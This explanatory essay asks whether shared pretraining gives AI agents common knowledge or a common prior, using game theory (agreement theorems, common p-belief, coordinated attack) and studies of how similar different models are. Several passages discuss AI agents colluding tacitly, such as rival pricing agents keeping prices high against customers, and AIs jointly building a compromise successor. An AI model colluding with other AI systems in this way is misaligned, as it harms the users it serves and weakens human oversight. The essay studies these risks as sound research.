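# Does shared pretraining data give AI systems approximate common knowledge?

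## What does it mean for AI systems to have common knowledge?

In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Theorists use the idea to explain how people who cannot talk to each other still manage to coordinate, and why they sometimes fail even when each of them has all the relevant facts. The idea matters for AI because large language models (programs that learn from a vast collection of human writing and then produce text) now work as agents that write code or set prices, and they increasingly interact with other language models. Many of these models learned from overlapping text, and some people infer that they will coordinate far more easily than humans do. That would help two self-driving cars pass each other on a narrow road, but it could also help the pricing agents of two rival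 shops collude.

### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) states the case compactly. It points out that many AI agents run on language models that learned from similar text and share much of their design, and that some run on the same model with light adaptation. Language models also give similar answers in many domains even when nothing rewards them for matching. And because a model can take in a lot of information quickly, it may be better than a person at spotting a focal point, which is an option that agents choose because it stands out to all of them, though its payoff is no better. The paper offers these points as grounds for an experiment, in which instances of one model matched each other far more often than humans did. Most of the points concern similarity, and two agents can be similar without either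 having any belief about the other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can go wrong, comes closer to discussing beliefs. Developers derive many systems from one underlying model, and the survey suggests, in a single hedged sentence, that such systems may find it easier to reason about one another. A small experiment in the same survey points the other way. The experimenters took two copies of GPT-3.5 and trained one further on the American convention of yielding to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. The two copies then had to clear a path in simulated traffic. They failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. The failures are unsurprising because the experimenters built in the clash, but it is informative that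 a common origin did not help the two copies notice the clash or work around it.

The argument appeared earlier, and more bluntly, outside the journals. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that similar training is "even more true of humans", who still coordinate badly. A commenter asked the post's author to imagine billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all of whom decide that they ought to be in charge. The author replied that "they" would not collectively decide anything, because cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is not trivial. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on decision theory, replied to the post that he does expect AI systems to coordinate well, but by a different mechanism. They could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. That requires communication and presumably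 some way of checking what the successor will do, but not shared pretraining.

Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, is sceptical about collusion but accepts that some conditions make it easier for AI systems to collude against their users. He lists similarity of the actors, for example in their histories and objectives, and separately lists common knowledge of the favourable circumstances. He concludes that nobody should treat collusion as inevitable, because designers can arrange the opposite conditions, such as diverse systems with little shared knowledge of their situation. Whether or not his optimism is justified, he is right to treat similarity and common knowledge separately, because agents could be alike without knowing it.

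Research on pricing software contains a similar dispute. Sellers who want to keep prices high without communicating must find a common price and predict how rivals would respond to a cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) sets out the view that both tasks are easier when rivals use the seller's own decision rule. In the markets it examines, however, mixing different language models did not by itself reduce collusion; only a market in which every seller ran a different model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences in time horizon, data access and algorithm do weaken or eliminate high prices. The two findings are in tension, and neither isolates what the sellers believe about each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also raises a measurement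 problem, since shared training data and similar architectures can make agents look coordinated when their behaviour is merely correlated.

Direct tests of coordination without communication give the doubters some support. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with humans and found that the models often did as well or better, but struggled when the obvious answer depended on culture or on common sense about numbers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal to the other only with a light. Gemini 3 Pro chose "on" to mean cat, but GPT-5.2, receiving the signal, took "on" to mean dog and described this in its written reasoning as the natural convention.

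### What two instances share

A model's weights are the many numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions and behaves as they want. After that, the weights usually stay fixed, but the context changes from one use to the next. The context consists of the instructions, conversation and documents available to the model when it responds. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Copies are cheap, and Hammond and colleagues observe that one costly training run can serve millions of them.

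Two instances of one model (a same-model pair) have identical weights but may have nothing in common in their contexts. A cross-model pair has different weights, though overlapping pretraining text may have pushed both models towards the same answers. A model can also learn from its context, in the sense that a rule stated there changes what it does next, but Hayler and colleagues stress that this does not change the weights. Other instances therefore don't learn the rule unless somebody passes it on.

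Here, an instance "knows" or "believes" something if its weights and context together lead it to answer and act as if it were true, so none of this requires a theory of machine minds.

### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and two relatives

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, even if they don't know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives an example in which every student arrives at class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Then one student says it out loud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows. Beliefs about another agent's beliefs, or about its beliefs about beliefs, are called higher-order beliefs.

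A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nobody can check infinitely many conditions one by one, but Robert Aumann found a way around this in 1976 by describing an agent's knowledge in terms of the situations it cannot tell apart. An event is self-evident if, whenever it occurs, every agent knows that it has occurred. A fact *F* is then common knowledge in a situation *s* exactly when some self-evident event contains *s* and guarantees *F*.

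A gauge that reads 1, 2, 3 or 4 can illustrate the definition. Ann's display shows only "low" (1 or 2) or "high" (3 or 4). Bob's shows "1", "middle" (2 or 3) or "4". Suppose the gauge reads 2, and consider the fact that the reading is below 4. Ann sees "low", so she knows this fact. Bob sees "middle", so he knows it too, and they have mutual knowledge. But Bob cannot rule out a 3, and if the reading were 3, Ann would see "high" and could not rule out a 4. Bob therefore does not know that Ann knows the fact, so the second statement in the definition's list is false and the fact is not common knowledge.

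Aumann's test gives the same result in fewer steps. A self-evident event that contains 2 must also contain 1, since Ann cannot tell 1 from 2. It must contain 3, since Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, and then 4, since Ann cannot tell 3 from 4. The only self-evident event is therefore the full range of readings, which includes 4, so it is not common knowledge that the reading is below 4. If Bob had a display like Ann's, the event "1 or 2" would be self-evident, and it would be common knowledge that the reading is below 4.

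For two instances, the displays are their weights and contexts, since an instance has nothing else to tell situations apart with. The model assumes that agents draw every inference their information allows, which is more than language models or people actually do. It also assumes, less visibly, that Ann and Bob understand how each other's displays work and that each can rely on the other's understanding. This second assumption is harmless for people in a classroom, but for AI systems it is much of what must be shown to support the claim about shared training.

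Dov Monderer and Dov Samet relaxed the definition in 1989 by replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*", which gives common *p*-belief. The counterpart of a self-evident event is a *p*-evident event, one that every agent gives probability at least *p* whenever it occurs. A fact is common *p*-belief when a *p*-evident event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, every agent gives the fact probability at least *p*. Suppose a teacher announces a test to two students, and each student, if she hears it, thinks there is a 95% chance that the other heard it too. The event "both heard" is then 0.95-evident. When both do hear, it is common 0.95-belief between them that there will be a test, even though neither knows that the other heard.

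Agents have a common prior if each agent's beliefs come from conditioning the same probability distribution on that agent's own information. For example, two people might both start out thinking that a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. One sees it land heads twice and moves to 80% for double-headed, while the other sees nothing and stays at 50%. They have a common prior because they disagree only as a result of what they have seen. If the second person had started at 10%, and no difference in information explained it, they would not have a common prior. Agents can also share a prior without knowing that they share it.

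### A game with a threshold of two thirds

A small game can show how much common knowledge is worth. Two instances choose A or B at the same time, without communicating. A always gives a payoff of 0. B gives a payoff of 1 if the state of the world is good and the other instance also chooses B, and −2 otherwise.

| One instance's payoff | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses A, in either state | 0 | 0 |
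| It chooses B, state good | −2 | 1 |
| It chooses B, state bad | −2 | −2 |

Let *q* be the probability that an instance gives to "the state is good and the other chooses B". Its expected payoff from B is

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−2) = 3*q* − 2,

which is at least the safe 0 only when *q* is at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the two actions are equally good.

The threshold applies to *q*, the probability that both the state is good and the other instance chooses B. If an instance gives each event an 80% probability and treats them as independent, *q* is 0.64 and it should choose A. If it gives the good state 80% and thinks the other will choose B exactly when the state is good, *q* is 0.8 and B has an expected payoff of 0.4.

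Now suppose the state is certainly good and both instances know it. If both choose B, each gets 1, and if both choose A, each gets 0. In either case, neither would gain by switching alone. A is the risk-dominant action, meaning the better one for an agent who thinks the other equally likely to take either, because B is worth −1/2 at *q* = 1/2. An instance therefore needs a positive reason to expect its partner to choose B, and the partner, who faces the same payoffs, needs a reason to expect B in return. Each agent's expectation depends on what it thinks the other expects it to do, so higher-order beliefs matter even in a game with only two actions.

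Similarity alone does not get a pair over the threshold. Two instances that always choose A have an agreement rate (the probability that two independent agents give the same answer) of 1, but they earn nothing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses a possible shortcut called evidential reasoning. An agent that faces a near-copy may treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, reasoning that "if I choose B, it probably will too". If the state is sure to be good, this reasoning brings *q* close to 1. But decision theorists dispute whether one's own choice should count as evidence in this way, and the agent must already believe that its partner is a near-copy in a similar enough context.

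### What might be commonly known

"Common knowledge" always needs an object, and shared training is much more plausible as a source for some objects than for others.

Shared pretraining data works best for general facts about the world. Two models trained on encyclopaedias will both have learned that Paris is the capital of France, and the same text contains plenty of evidence that everyone else knows this too. But the state in the game is current information, so an instance has to learn from its context whether the state is good today.

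The payoffs also come from the context. In their theoretical model, Ballestero and colleagues assume that the two players' options carry the same labels and that both players commonly know this. The assumption is standard, and reasonable for an experiment in which everyone gets the same instructions. But it is an assumption about the contexts, and shared pretraining would not make it true of two agents whose owners wrote their instructions separately.

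It is less clear whether AI systems can have common knowledge of each other's rationality. B is worth choosing only if the partner works out the game and acts on the result, and pretraining text describes plenty of people who do neither. A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will do so. In the cat-and-dog game, the first player could pay to remove a wall to let the partner see the animal, which is the best option for strangers without an agreed signal. Hayler and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a small model, took this option, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal it saw.

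Conventions depend on whether human writing favors one option. When people have to match each other on heads or tails, they mostly choose heads, and a model trained on human text could plausibly learn that preference. People have no comparable habit of linking a light with a cat. David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) gave the first explicit analysis of common knowledge, asked what shared evidence could make a regularity common knowledge, which requires more than each agent having the habit.

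The last question is whether instances have common knowledge of each other's training, on which the inference from similarity depends. An instance cannot learn from its weights who its partner is in a particular game. It can learn this from its context, but the information is private unless the partner's context has a matching line and both instances can count on that. Even then, the information may not help. When Hayler and colleagues told models that they were playing with an identical instance, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. After the message, it otherwise turned on the light regardless of the animal, which gave its partner no information.

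## How much common knowledge does coordination require?

An instance that knows it faces a copy of itself still needs some idea of what the copy will do. Game theorists have worked out how much of this knowledge agents need, and the amount varies from one result to the next. One of the best-known results requires no common knowledge.

### Agreement about facts

The oldest of these results concerns beliefs rather than actions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even though the two people may have quite different information. A posterior is the probability that a person gives to the event after taking in her own information.

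The gauge that reads 1 to 4 shows why mutual knowledge is not enough. Suppose Ann and Bob start out thinking the four readings equally likely. Ann's display still shows "low" or "high", but Bob's now shows only whether the reading is 4. The reading is 1, and they want to know whether it is at one of the extremes, 1 or 4. Ann sees "low" and gives this a probability of one half. Bob can rule out only the 4, so he gives it one third. Ann knows Bob's figure, because he would see the same thing at 1 and at 2. Bob knows Ann's figure, because it is one half whether she sees "low" or "high". They have a common prior and know each other's posteriors, yet they disagree. Their posteriors are not common knowledge, because Bob does not know that Ann knows his figure. For all he knows, the reading is 3, in which case Ann would see "high" and could not tell whether Bob was looking at a 4.

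If they announce their figures in turn, they end up agreeing. Ann says one half, and Bob learns nothing from this. Bob says one third, which makes it public that the reading is not 4. If it were 3, Ann would now know that and change her figure to zero. When she repeats one half, Bob can rule out 3, and he also changes his figure to one half.

The proof uses the fact that if the posteriors are common knowledge, some self-evident event has occurred within which Ann's posterior is constant and so is Bob's. Averaging Ann's posterior over everything her display might show within that event gives the prior probability of the disputed fact, conditional on the event. Because her posterior is constant there, it equals that probability. The same is true of Bob's, so their posteriors are equal. This last step requires a common prior, because with different priors the two averages could differ.

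Monderer and Samet replaced common knowledge with common *p*-belief and showed that the posteriors can then differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) improved the bound to 1 − *p*. In his proof, both agents give probability at least *p* to the same set of situations. If the disputed event has probability *m* within that set, each agent's posterior must lie between *pm* and *pm* + (1 − *p*), so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − *p*.

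At *p* = 0.95, the older bound allows the two posteriors to differ by ten percentage points and the newer one by five. Neeman gives an example that reaches his bound. For this *p*, it is equivalent to drawing one ball from 21, where one ball is numbered 1, nineteen are numbered 2 and one is numbered 3. Ann learns only whether the ball is a 3, and Bob learns only whether it is a 1. When the ball is a 2, Ann is certain that the number is below 3, while Bob gives this a probability of 19/20. Both also give a probability of 19/20 to the ball being a 2, so that event is 0.95-evident and their two posteriors are common 0.95-belief.

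The theorem is a useful test, since two agents who keep disagreeing openly either lack a common prior or do not reason correctly from it. It helps little with the choice between A and B, because two instances can agree completely that the state is good and still both choose A.

### Equilibrium with and without common knowledge

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best given the others' strategies. When the state is known to be good, "both choose B" and "both choose A" are each a Nash equilibrium of the two-instance game. Many theorists assumed that equilibrium depended on common knowledge, including Aumann, who wrote in 1987 that "the common knowledge assumption underlies all of game theory and much of economic theory". He later changed his mind, and *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) explains why.

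They first observe that if each player is rational (meaning that she does the best she can given her beliefs), knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has to know what anybody else knows. In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin are in equilibrium even though Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin is irrational.

Players usually don't know what the others will do, but have conjectures, which are probabilities for the others' actions. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger prove that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose must be a best reply to her conjecture about him, because he knows that she is rational and knows her payoffs and her conjecture. The same holds for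 any action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose, and this is what equilibrium means. The argument requires only one level of knowledge about the other player.

Even one level of knowledge is hard to reach when it is knowledge of someone else's conjecture. The two theorists imagine a woman buying a car who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and therefore knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of the story. An AI instance might be in her position if its context included records of how its own model usually plays, and if it knew that its partner had seen them.

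With three or more players, the requirements are stronger. The players must have a common prior, their payoffs and rationality must be mutual knowledge, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. One reason is that two players may have different conjectures about a third. But even if they all agree about each player individually, one of them may think the others' choices are correlated. Suppose Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails, and she wins if they match while he wins if they don't. A third player, Matt, can take a safe 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the safe 2. But if Matt thinks they will match three quarters of the time, the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. The players are then not in equilibrium,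 even though all three can be rational and agree that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails.

Aumann and Brandenburger construct a version of this case in which the players have a common prior and know each other's conjectures to any chosen finite depth. In another version, the conjectures are common knowledge but there is no common prior. A common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures rule out the case only when they hold together. Rowena, who knows her own choice, assigns a match a probability of one half, while Matt assigns it three quarters. By the agreement theorem, if they had a common prior and these probabilities were common knowledge, the probabilities would have to be equal.

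These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Two instances that always choose B are in equilibrium whenever the state is good, even if neither has any belief about the other. Shared training could produce coordinated behaviour like this without any of the knowledge in these theorems, though the two instances would also choose B when the state was bad.

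In 1987 Aumann studied a different kind of equilibrium, correlated equilibrium, which doesn't require players to know each other's conjectures. It is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that a player who learns only her own part does best by following it, provided the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are an everyday example, since a driver who sees green does best to go if the driver on the other road sees red and stops. As Aumann and Brandenburger summarise the 1987 result, if the players have a common prior and are rational in every possible situation, their actions across all situations follow a correlated equilibrium.

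This framework requires a more ambitious prior. A situation includes what every player does in it, so the players must share probabilities for each other's behaviour as well as for the outside world. Two models could agree on everything in an encyclopaedia and still lack such a prior. Economists have doubts about the assumption even for people. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* ends by expressing dissatisfaction with justifications of Nash equilibrium based on what players know, partly because of concerns about the common prior.

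### Acting together over an unreliable channel

In 1990, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed a problem in which coordination requires common knowledge. In the version in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin 1996), two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. The first general learns whether the enemy is unprepared. If it is, a joint attack will succeed, but a general who attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and any messenger may get lost. They want to attack together at least sometimes, but never against a prepared enemy and never alone.

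No system of messages can achieve this. The second general cannot attack before he hears anything, because the enemy may be prepared. The first general sends word but cannot tell whether it arrived, so he cannot attack without a confirmation. The second general sends one, but he cannot tell whether it arrived either. Each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt. Perfectly reliable messengers would not help if their travel time were slightly uncertain and the generals had no synchronised clocks. Each further level of knowledge would then take a little more time, and the generals would never reach common knowledge.

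The impossibility depends on the word "never". Suppose a commander gives both generals their rules in advance and cares only about the average result. He can order the first to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and the second to attack whenever the message arrives. If messengers are reliable enough, the plan nearly always works. Morris and Shin suggest that processors in a computer system are usually in this position, because they follow their designers' rules. Agents that one developer has built to carry out a joint plan may be too, but the pricing agents of two rival shops are not.

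When each general decides for himself, the outcome depends on how close they come to common knowledge. In Morris and Shin's version, each general gets a payoff of 1 from a joint attack, −*M* if he attacks and the attack fails, and 0 if he stays put. With *M* = 2, this is the two-instance game, where B is the attack. Suppose the state is good half the time and the first instance can see it. Whenever the state is good, one message goes to the second instance. It arrives with probability 0.95, and nobody confirms it. One plan is for the first instance to choose B whenever the state is good, and for the second to choose B whenever the message arrives.

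When the state is good, the first instance assigns probability 0.95 to its partner choosing B, so its expected payoff from B is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85, compared with 0 from A. When the message arrives, the second instance is sure of a payoff of 1 from B. When no message arrives, it assigns the good state a probability of only 0.025/0.525, or about 5%, and its expected payoff from B is nearly −1.9, so it chooses A. Neither instance gains by departing from the plan, and both choose B in 95% of good states. The event "the state is good and the message arrived" is 0.95-evident, so whenever it occurs the good state is common 0.95-belief, well above the threshold of two thirds.

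The threshold is *M*/(*M* + 1) in general, so a worse mistake would raise it. A probability of 0.95 is enough if *M* is at most 19. With *M* = 100, the threshold is about 0.99, so the plan fails.

Monderer and Samet proved the general result that if an equilibrium is strict when the payoffs are common knowledge, it remains an equilibrium when they are common *p*-belief, for some *p* below 1. An equilibrium is strict if any player who departs from it alone does worse. The proof gives the players a rule that each has reason to follow if the others do. In the two-instance game, the rule is to choose B exactly when it is common 2/3-belief that the state is good. When that condition holds, each instance believes with probability at least 2/3 that it also holds for the other, which will then choose B too, so B is worth choosing. Oyama (2015) points out in the lecture slides *Approximating Common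 Knowledge with Common Beliefs* that the players do not need a common prior. But coordination also depends heavily on the design of the channel. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, automatic confirmations of confirmations prevent the coordination that a single message would allow.

A common prior can do some of the work of communication if the joint action is not too risky. Change the game so that an instance choosing A in the good state also loses 2 if its partner chooses B. The threshold for B then falls to two fifths. Morris and Shin report a theorem by Atsushi Kajii and Morris for agents with a common prior and any *p* below one half. It says that an event with prior probability 1 − δ is common *p*-belief with probability at least

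1 − δ(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*).

If the state is good 95% of the time, this comes to 1 − 0.05 × 0.6/0.2 = 0.85. There is then an equilibrium in which both instances choose B at least 85% of the time, whatever messages they exchange, if any. The theorem gives no such guarantee when the threshold is above one half, as in the original game.

When people have many options, approximate common knowledge of a fact may also be too weak for them to coordinate on it. Morris and Shin describe two friends who want to meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They would like to meet at the bar when it is dry and at the restaurant when it is wet. One friend sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right, say, 95% of the time. The weather is therefore common 0.95-belief, but in every equilibrium they ignore it. Each friend does best to stand at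 the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by probability. The distance between one friend's dry-weather and wet-weather spots is therefore 0.9 times the other's. This holds in both directions, so each distance is 0.81 times itself and must be zero.

A continuous choice thus requires common 1-belief. With 101 evenly spaced meeting points, the sensible convention would survive only if the forecast were wrong at most 0.5% of the time. A pricing agent whose goal is to match a rival's price chooses from a similarly fine scale.

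### Three versions of almost common knowledge

Common *p*-belief is one of several ways to weaken common knowledge. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) compares it with two others and finds that different results depend on different versions.

Under iterated *p*-belief, each chain of beliefs holds separately. Ann believes the fact with probability at least *p*, believes to the same degree that Bob believes it, believes to the same degree that Bob believes she believes it, and so on. The same is true starting from Bob. Common *p*-belief is stricter because each agent must believe that both agents believe the fact, and a person can assign each of two claims a probability of at least *p* while assigning less than *p* to both being true.

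An example adapted from Morris shows the difference with a fair die. Ann learns which of the sets {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the roll, and Bob learns whether it is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. The roll is 3, the fact is "at most 3", and *p* is 0.6. Every separate chain of the form "Ann believes that Bob believes..." holds. But 1 and 3 are the only rolls at which both agents believe the fact, and 3 is the only roll at which both believe that they both believe it. Bob gives 3 a probability of one third, so common 0.6-belief fails at the next level.

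Morris constructs a case in which a fact is almost always iterated 0.999-belief but never even common 0.501-belief. His construction uses about 5 × 10^13213 possible situations, but he can prove only that such a case needs at least nine. It is therefore hard to say how often so large a gap between iterated and common belief would arise in practice.

The other version is weak common *p*-belief. A fact meets this condition if it is common *p*-belief given what the agents know, or would be if they ignored some of what they know. Ignoring information can help because extra information can destroy common *p*-belief. Two agents who know only that a fact holds 95% of the time have common 0.95-belief in it. If each then gets a different partial view of the situation, each may become unsure what the other has seen, and they can lose the common belief.

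According to Morris, equilibrium in a game like the one with A and B depends on common *p*-belief, and iterated *p*-belief cannot replace it, however high *p* is. Iterated *p*-belief matters instead when players follow a rule for a long time and then switch to the best reply to what the other has been doing. These players keep choosing the risky action exactly when the starting conditions for it are iterated *p*-belief, with *p* equal to the threshold. Morris admits that this way of adjusting is not especially compelling and that he chose it because it gives an exact match.

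Results about agreement and trade require only weak common *p*-belief. If two people with a common prior are willing to bet against each other, and their willingness is weak common *p*-belief, the gains they expect must be small. For a bet worth between 0 and 1, their valuations can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*), or 0.1 when *p* is 0.95.

These differences matter for AI systems because agreement is easier to reach than common *p*-belief. Two models with a common prior could come to agree closely on almost every question and still lack the common *p*-belief needed for a risky joint action.

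### Which equilibrium?

| Result | What the agents must share | How closely |
|---|---|---|
| Equal posteriors (Aumann) | A prior, and knowledge of each other's posteriors | Same prior, and common knowledge of the posteriors; under common *p*-belief they differ by at most 1 − *p* |
| Correlated equilibrium (Aumann, 1987) | A prior that covers everyone's actions | Same prior, with everyone rational in every situation |
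| Nash equilibrium, two players (Aumann and Brandenburger) | Payoffs, rationality and conjectures | Mutual knowledge |
| Nash equilibrium, three or more players (Aumann and Brandenburger) | A prior, payoffs, rationality and conjectures | Same prior, mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, and common knowledge of conjectures |
| Joint attack with no risk of attacking alone (Halpern and Moses) | The fact that the attack is on | Common knowledge |
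| Survival of a strict equilibrium with finitely many actions (Monderer and Samet) | Payoffs | Common *p*-belief with *p* near 1, and no common prior |
| A convention over a continuous range (Morris and Shin) | The circumstances that the convention depends on | Common 1-belief |
| Lasting joint action under slow adjustment (Morris) | The conditions under which each starts out taking the action | Iterated *p*-belief |
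| Little gain from betting (Morris) | A prior, and willingness to bet | Same prior, and weak common *p*-belief |

None of these results determines which of several equilibria the agents will play. In the worked case with *p* = 0.95, the plan that uses the message and the plan in which both instances always choose A are both equilibria. Neither common knowledge of the payoffs nor common knowledge that both instances are rational would rule out the second plan.

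The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a four-floor department store. Each should go to a given floor only if the other is likely to go there, and they can't settle on a floor by reasoning about each other's expectations. If they meet, it is probably at a focal point.

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2020), in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks*, face the same problem with larger groups. They study revolts that need only a certain fraction of the population, and relax common *p*-belief so that only that fraction has to hold it. Because the same game can have equilibria with revolts of different sizes, they say only that an equilibrium "supports" a revolt of a given size, not that the revolt will happen.

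## Does training on the same data give AI systems a common prior?

Aumann's agreement theorem and the three-player condition for Nash equilibrium both require a common prior. For AI systems, the obvious candidate is the text they all learned from. A prior is much harder to observe than the similarity of the systems' answers, which researchers have measured in several ways.

### How alike the answers are

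Two good models agree on most factual questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at the questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. On that second leaderboard, being from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer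 to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Exam writers include wrong answers meant to tempt people, so two students who had never met would also share some of their mistakes.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests that people had made to a chatbot, none of which had a right answer. They collected 50 responses to each request from every model and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. The maximum score is 1, and unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were that time is a river.

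In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a topic and a format. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of the metaphors for time from 15 newer models used a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They fairly criticize the original study for having no human baseline.

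In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different maker. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork. On a scale where 0 means that two sets of answers have the same meaning, the average distance was 0.738 between two people and 0.459 between two models. Models tend to write longer answers in a similar style, which could explain the gap, so they repeated the comparison with one-word answers only. People's answers still varied more, with an average distance of 0.850, against 0.708 for models. Five models from Meta's Llama family were hardly more alike than models from different makers.

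The similarity between models is real, even if some of the headline figures exaggerate it. But a shared tendency to compare time to a river is not a shared belief. Shared mistakes on factual questions are closer to evidence of a common prior, because they look like shared false beliefs. However, they show only which answer each model ranks first, while a prior also assigns a probability to each answer.

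### Where the likeness comes from

Other researchers compare models' representations, the patterns of numbers that a network produces internally when it processes an input. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that this trend continues in newer models if the image captions used for the comparison are clean and informative. The representations of a text model and an image model are still much less similar than those of two models of the same kind.

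*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the comparison to how representations affect a model's output. For each word, a model has an internal direction that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, largely aligns these directions in a language model with those in a vision model.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and concluded that they represent their inputs similarly but reason about them differently. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Part of the similarity therefore comes from the models' shared design. Untrained networks have no beliefs about the world, so similar representations are weak evidence of similar beliefs.

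Training data also matters. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much training data each pair shared. More overlap went with more similar representations, and the effect was strongest when the two networks also had similar tasks. Commercial models share some training data too. Li and colleagues list GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi as models that learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Developers keep the details of training private, so outsiders do not know how much data the models share, and Jiang and colleagues could not explain why particular models resembled each other. They suggest that one model may have learned from text that another produced.

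Models also have different cutoffs, the dates at which their training text ends, but this need not rule out a common prior. Agents with a common prior can have different information, and a model whose text ends a year later has more information. The different cutoffs are a problem only if the later text also leads the newer model to interpret the earlier text differently.

It would also be a problem if post-training gave two models different beliefs. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the excessive uniformity of models' answers probably begins in pretraining, although most researchers blame post-training. In their experiments, the examples used in the first stage of post-training could reveal and amplify the uniformity but not introduce it, and prompting alone could bring it out in models with no post-training. These findings concern the variety of models'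 answers rather than their beliefs. If one developer rewarded bold forecasts and another rewarded cautious ones, their models might give different probabilities on the same evidence even if their writing stayed similar, with both describing time as a river.

### One model as one prior

Economists call the common prior assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who used it in his 1967–68 work on games in which players lack information about each other. Under the doctrine, people's beliefs differ only because their information differs, so two doctors who had seen exactly the same things all their lives would agree about every patient.

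This is an idealisation for doctors, but it looks almost literally true of a same-model pair. The two instances are identical until their contexts are filled. Let *P* be the probabilities that their shared weights give with an empty context, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two contexts, which contain each instance's private information. If the first instance's beliefs are *P* conditional on *c*₁, and the second's are *P* conditional on *c*₂, then *P* is a common prior by definition.

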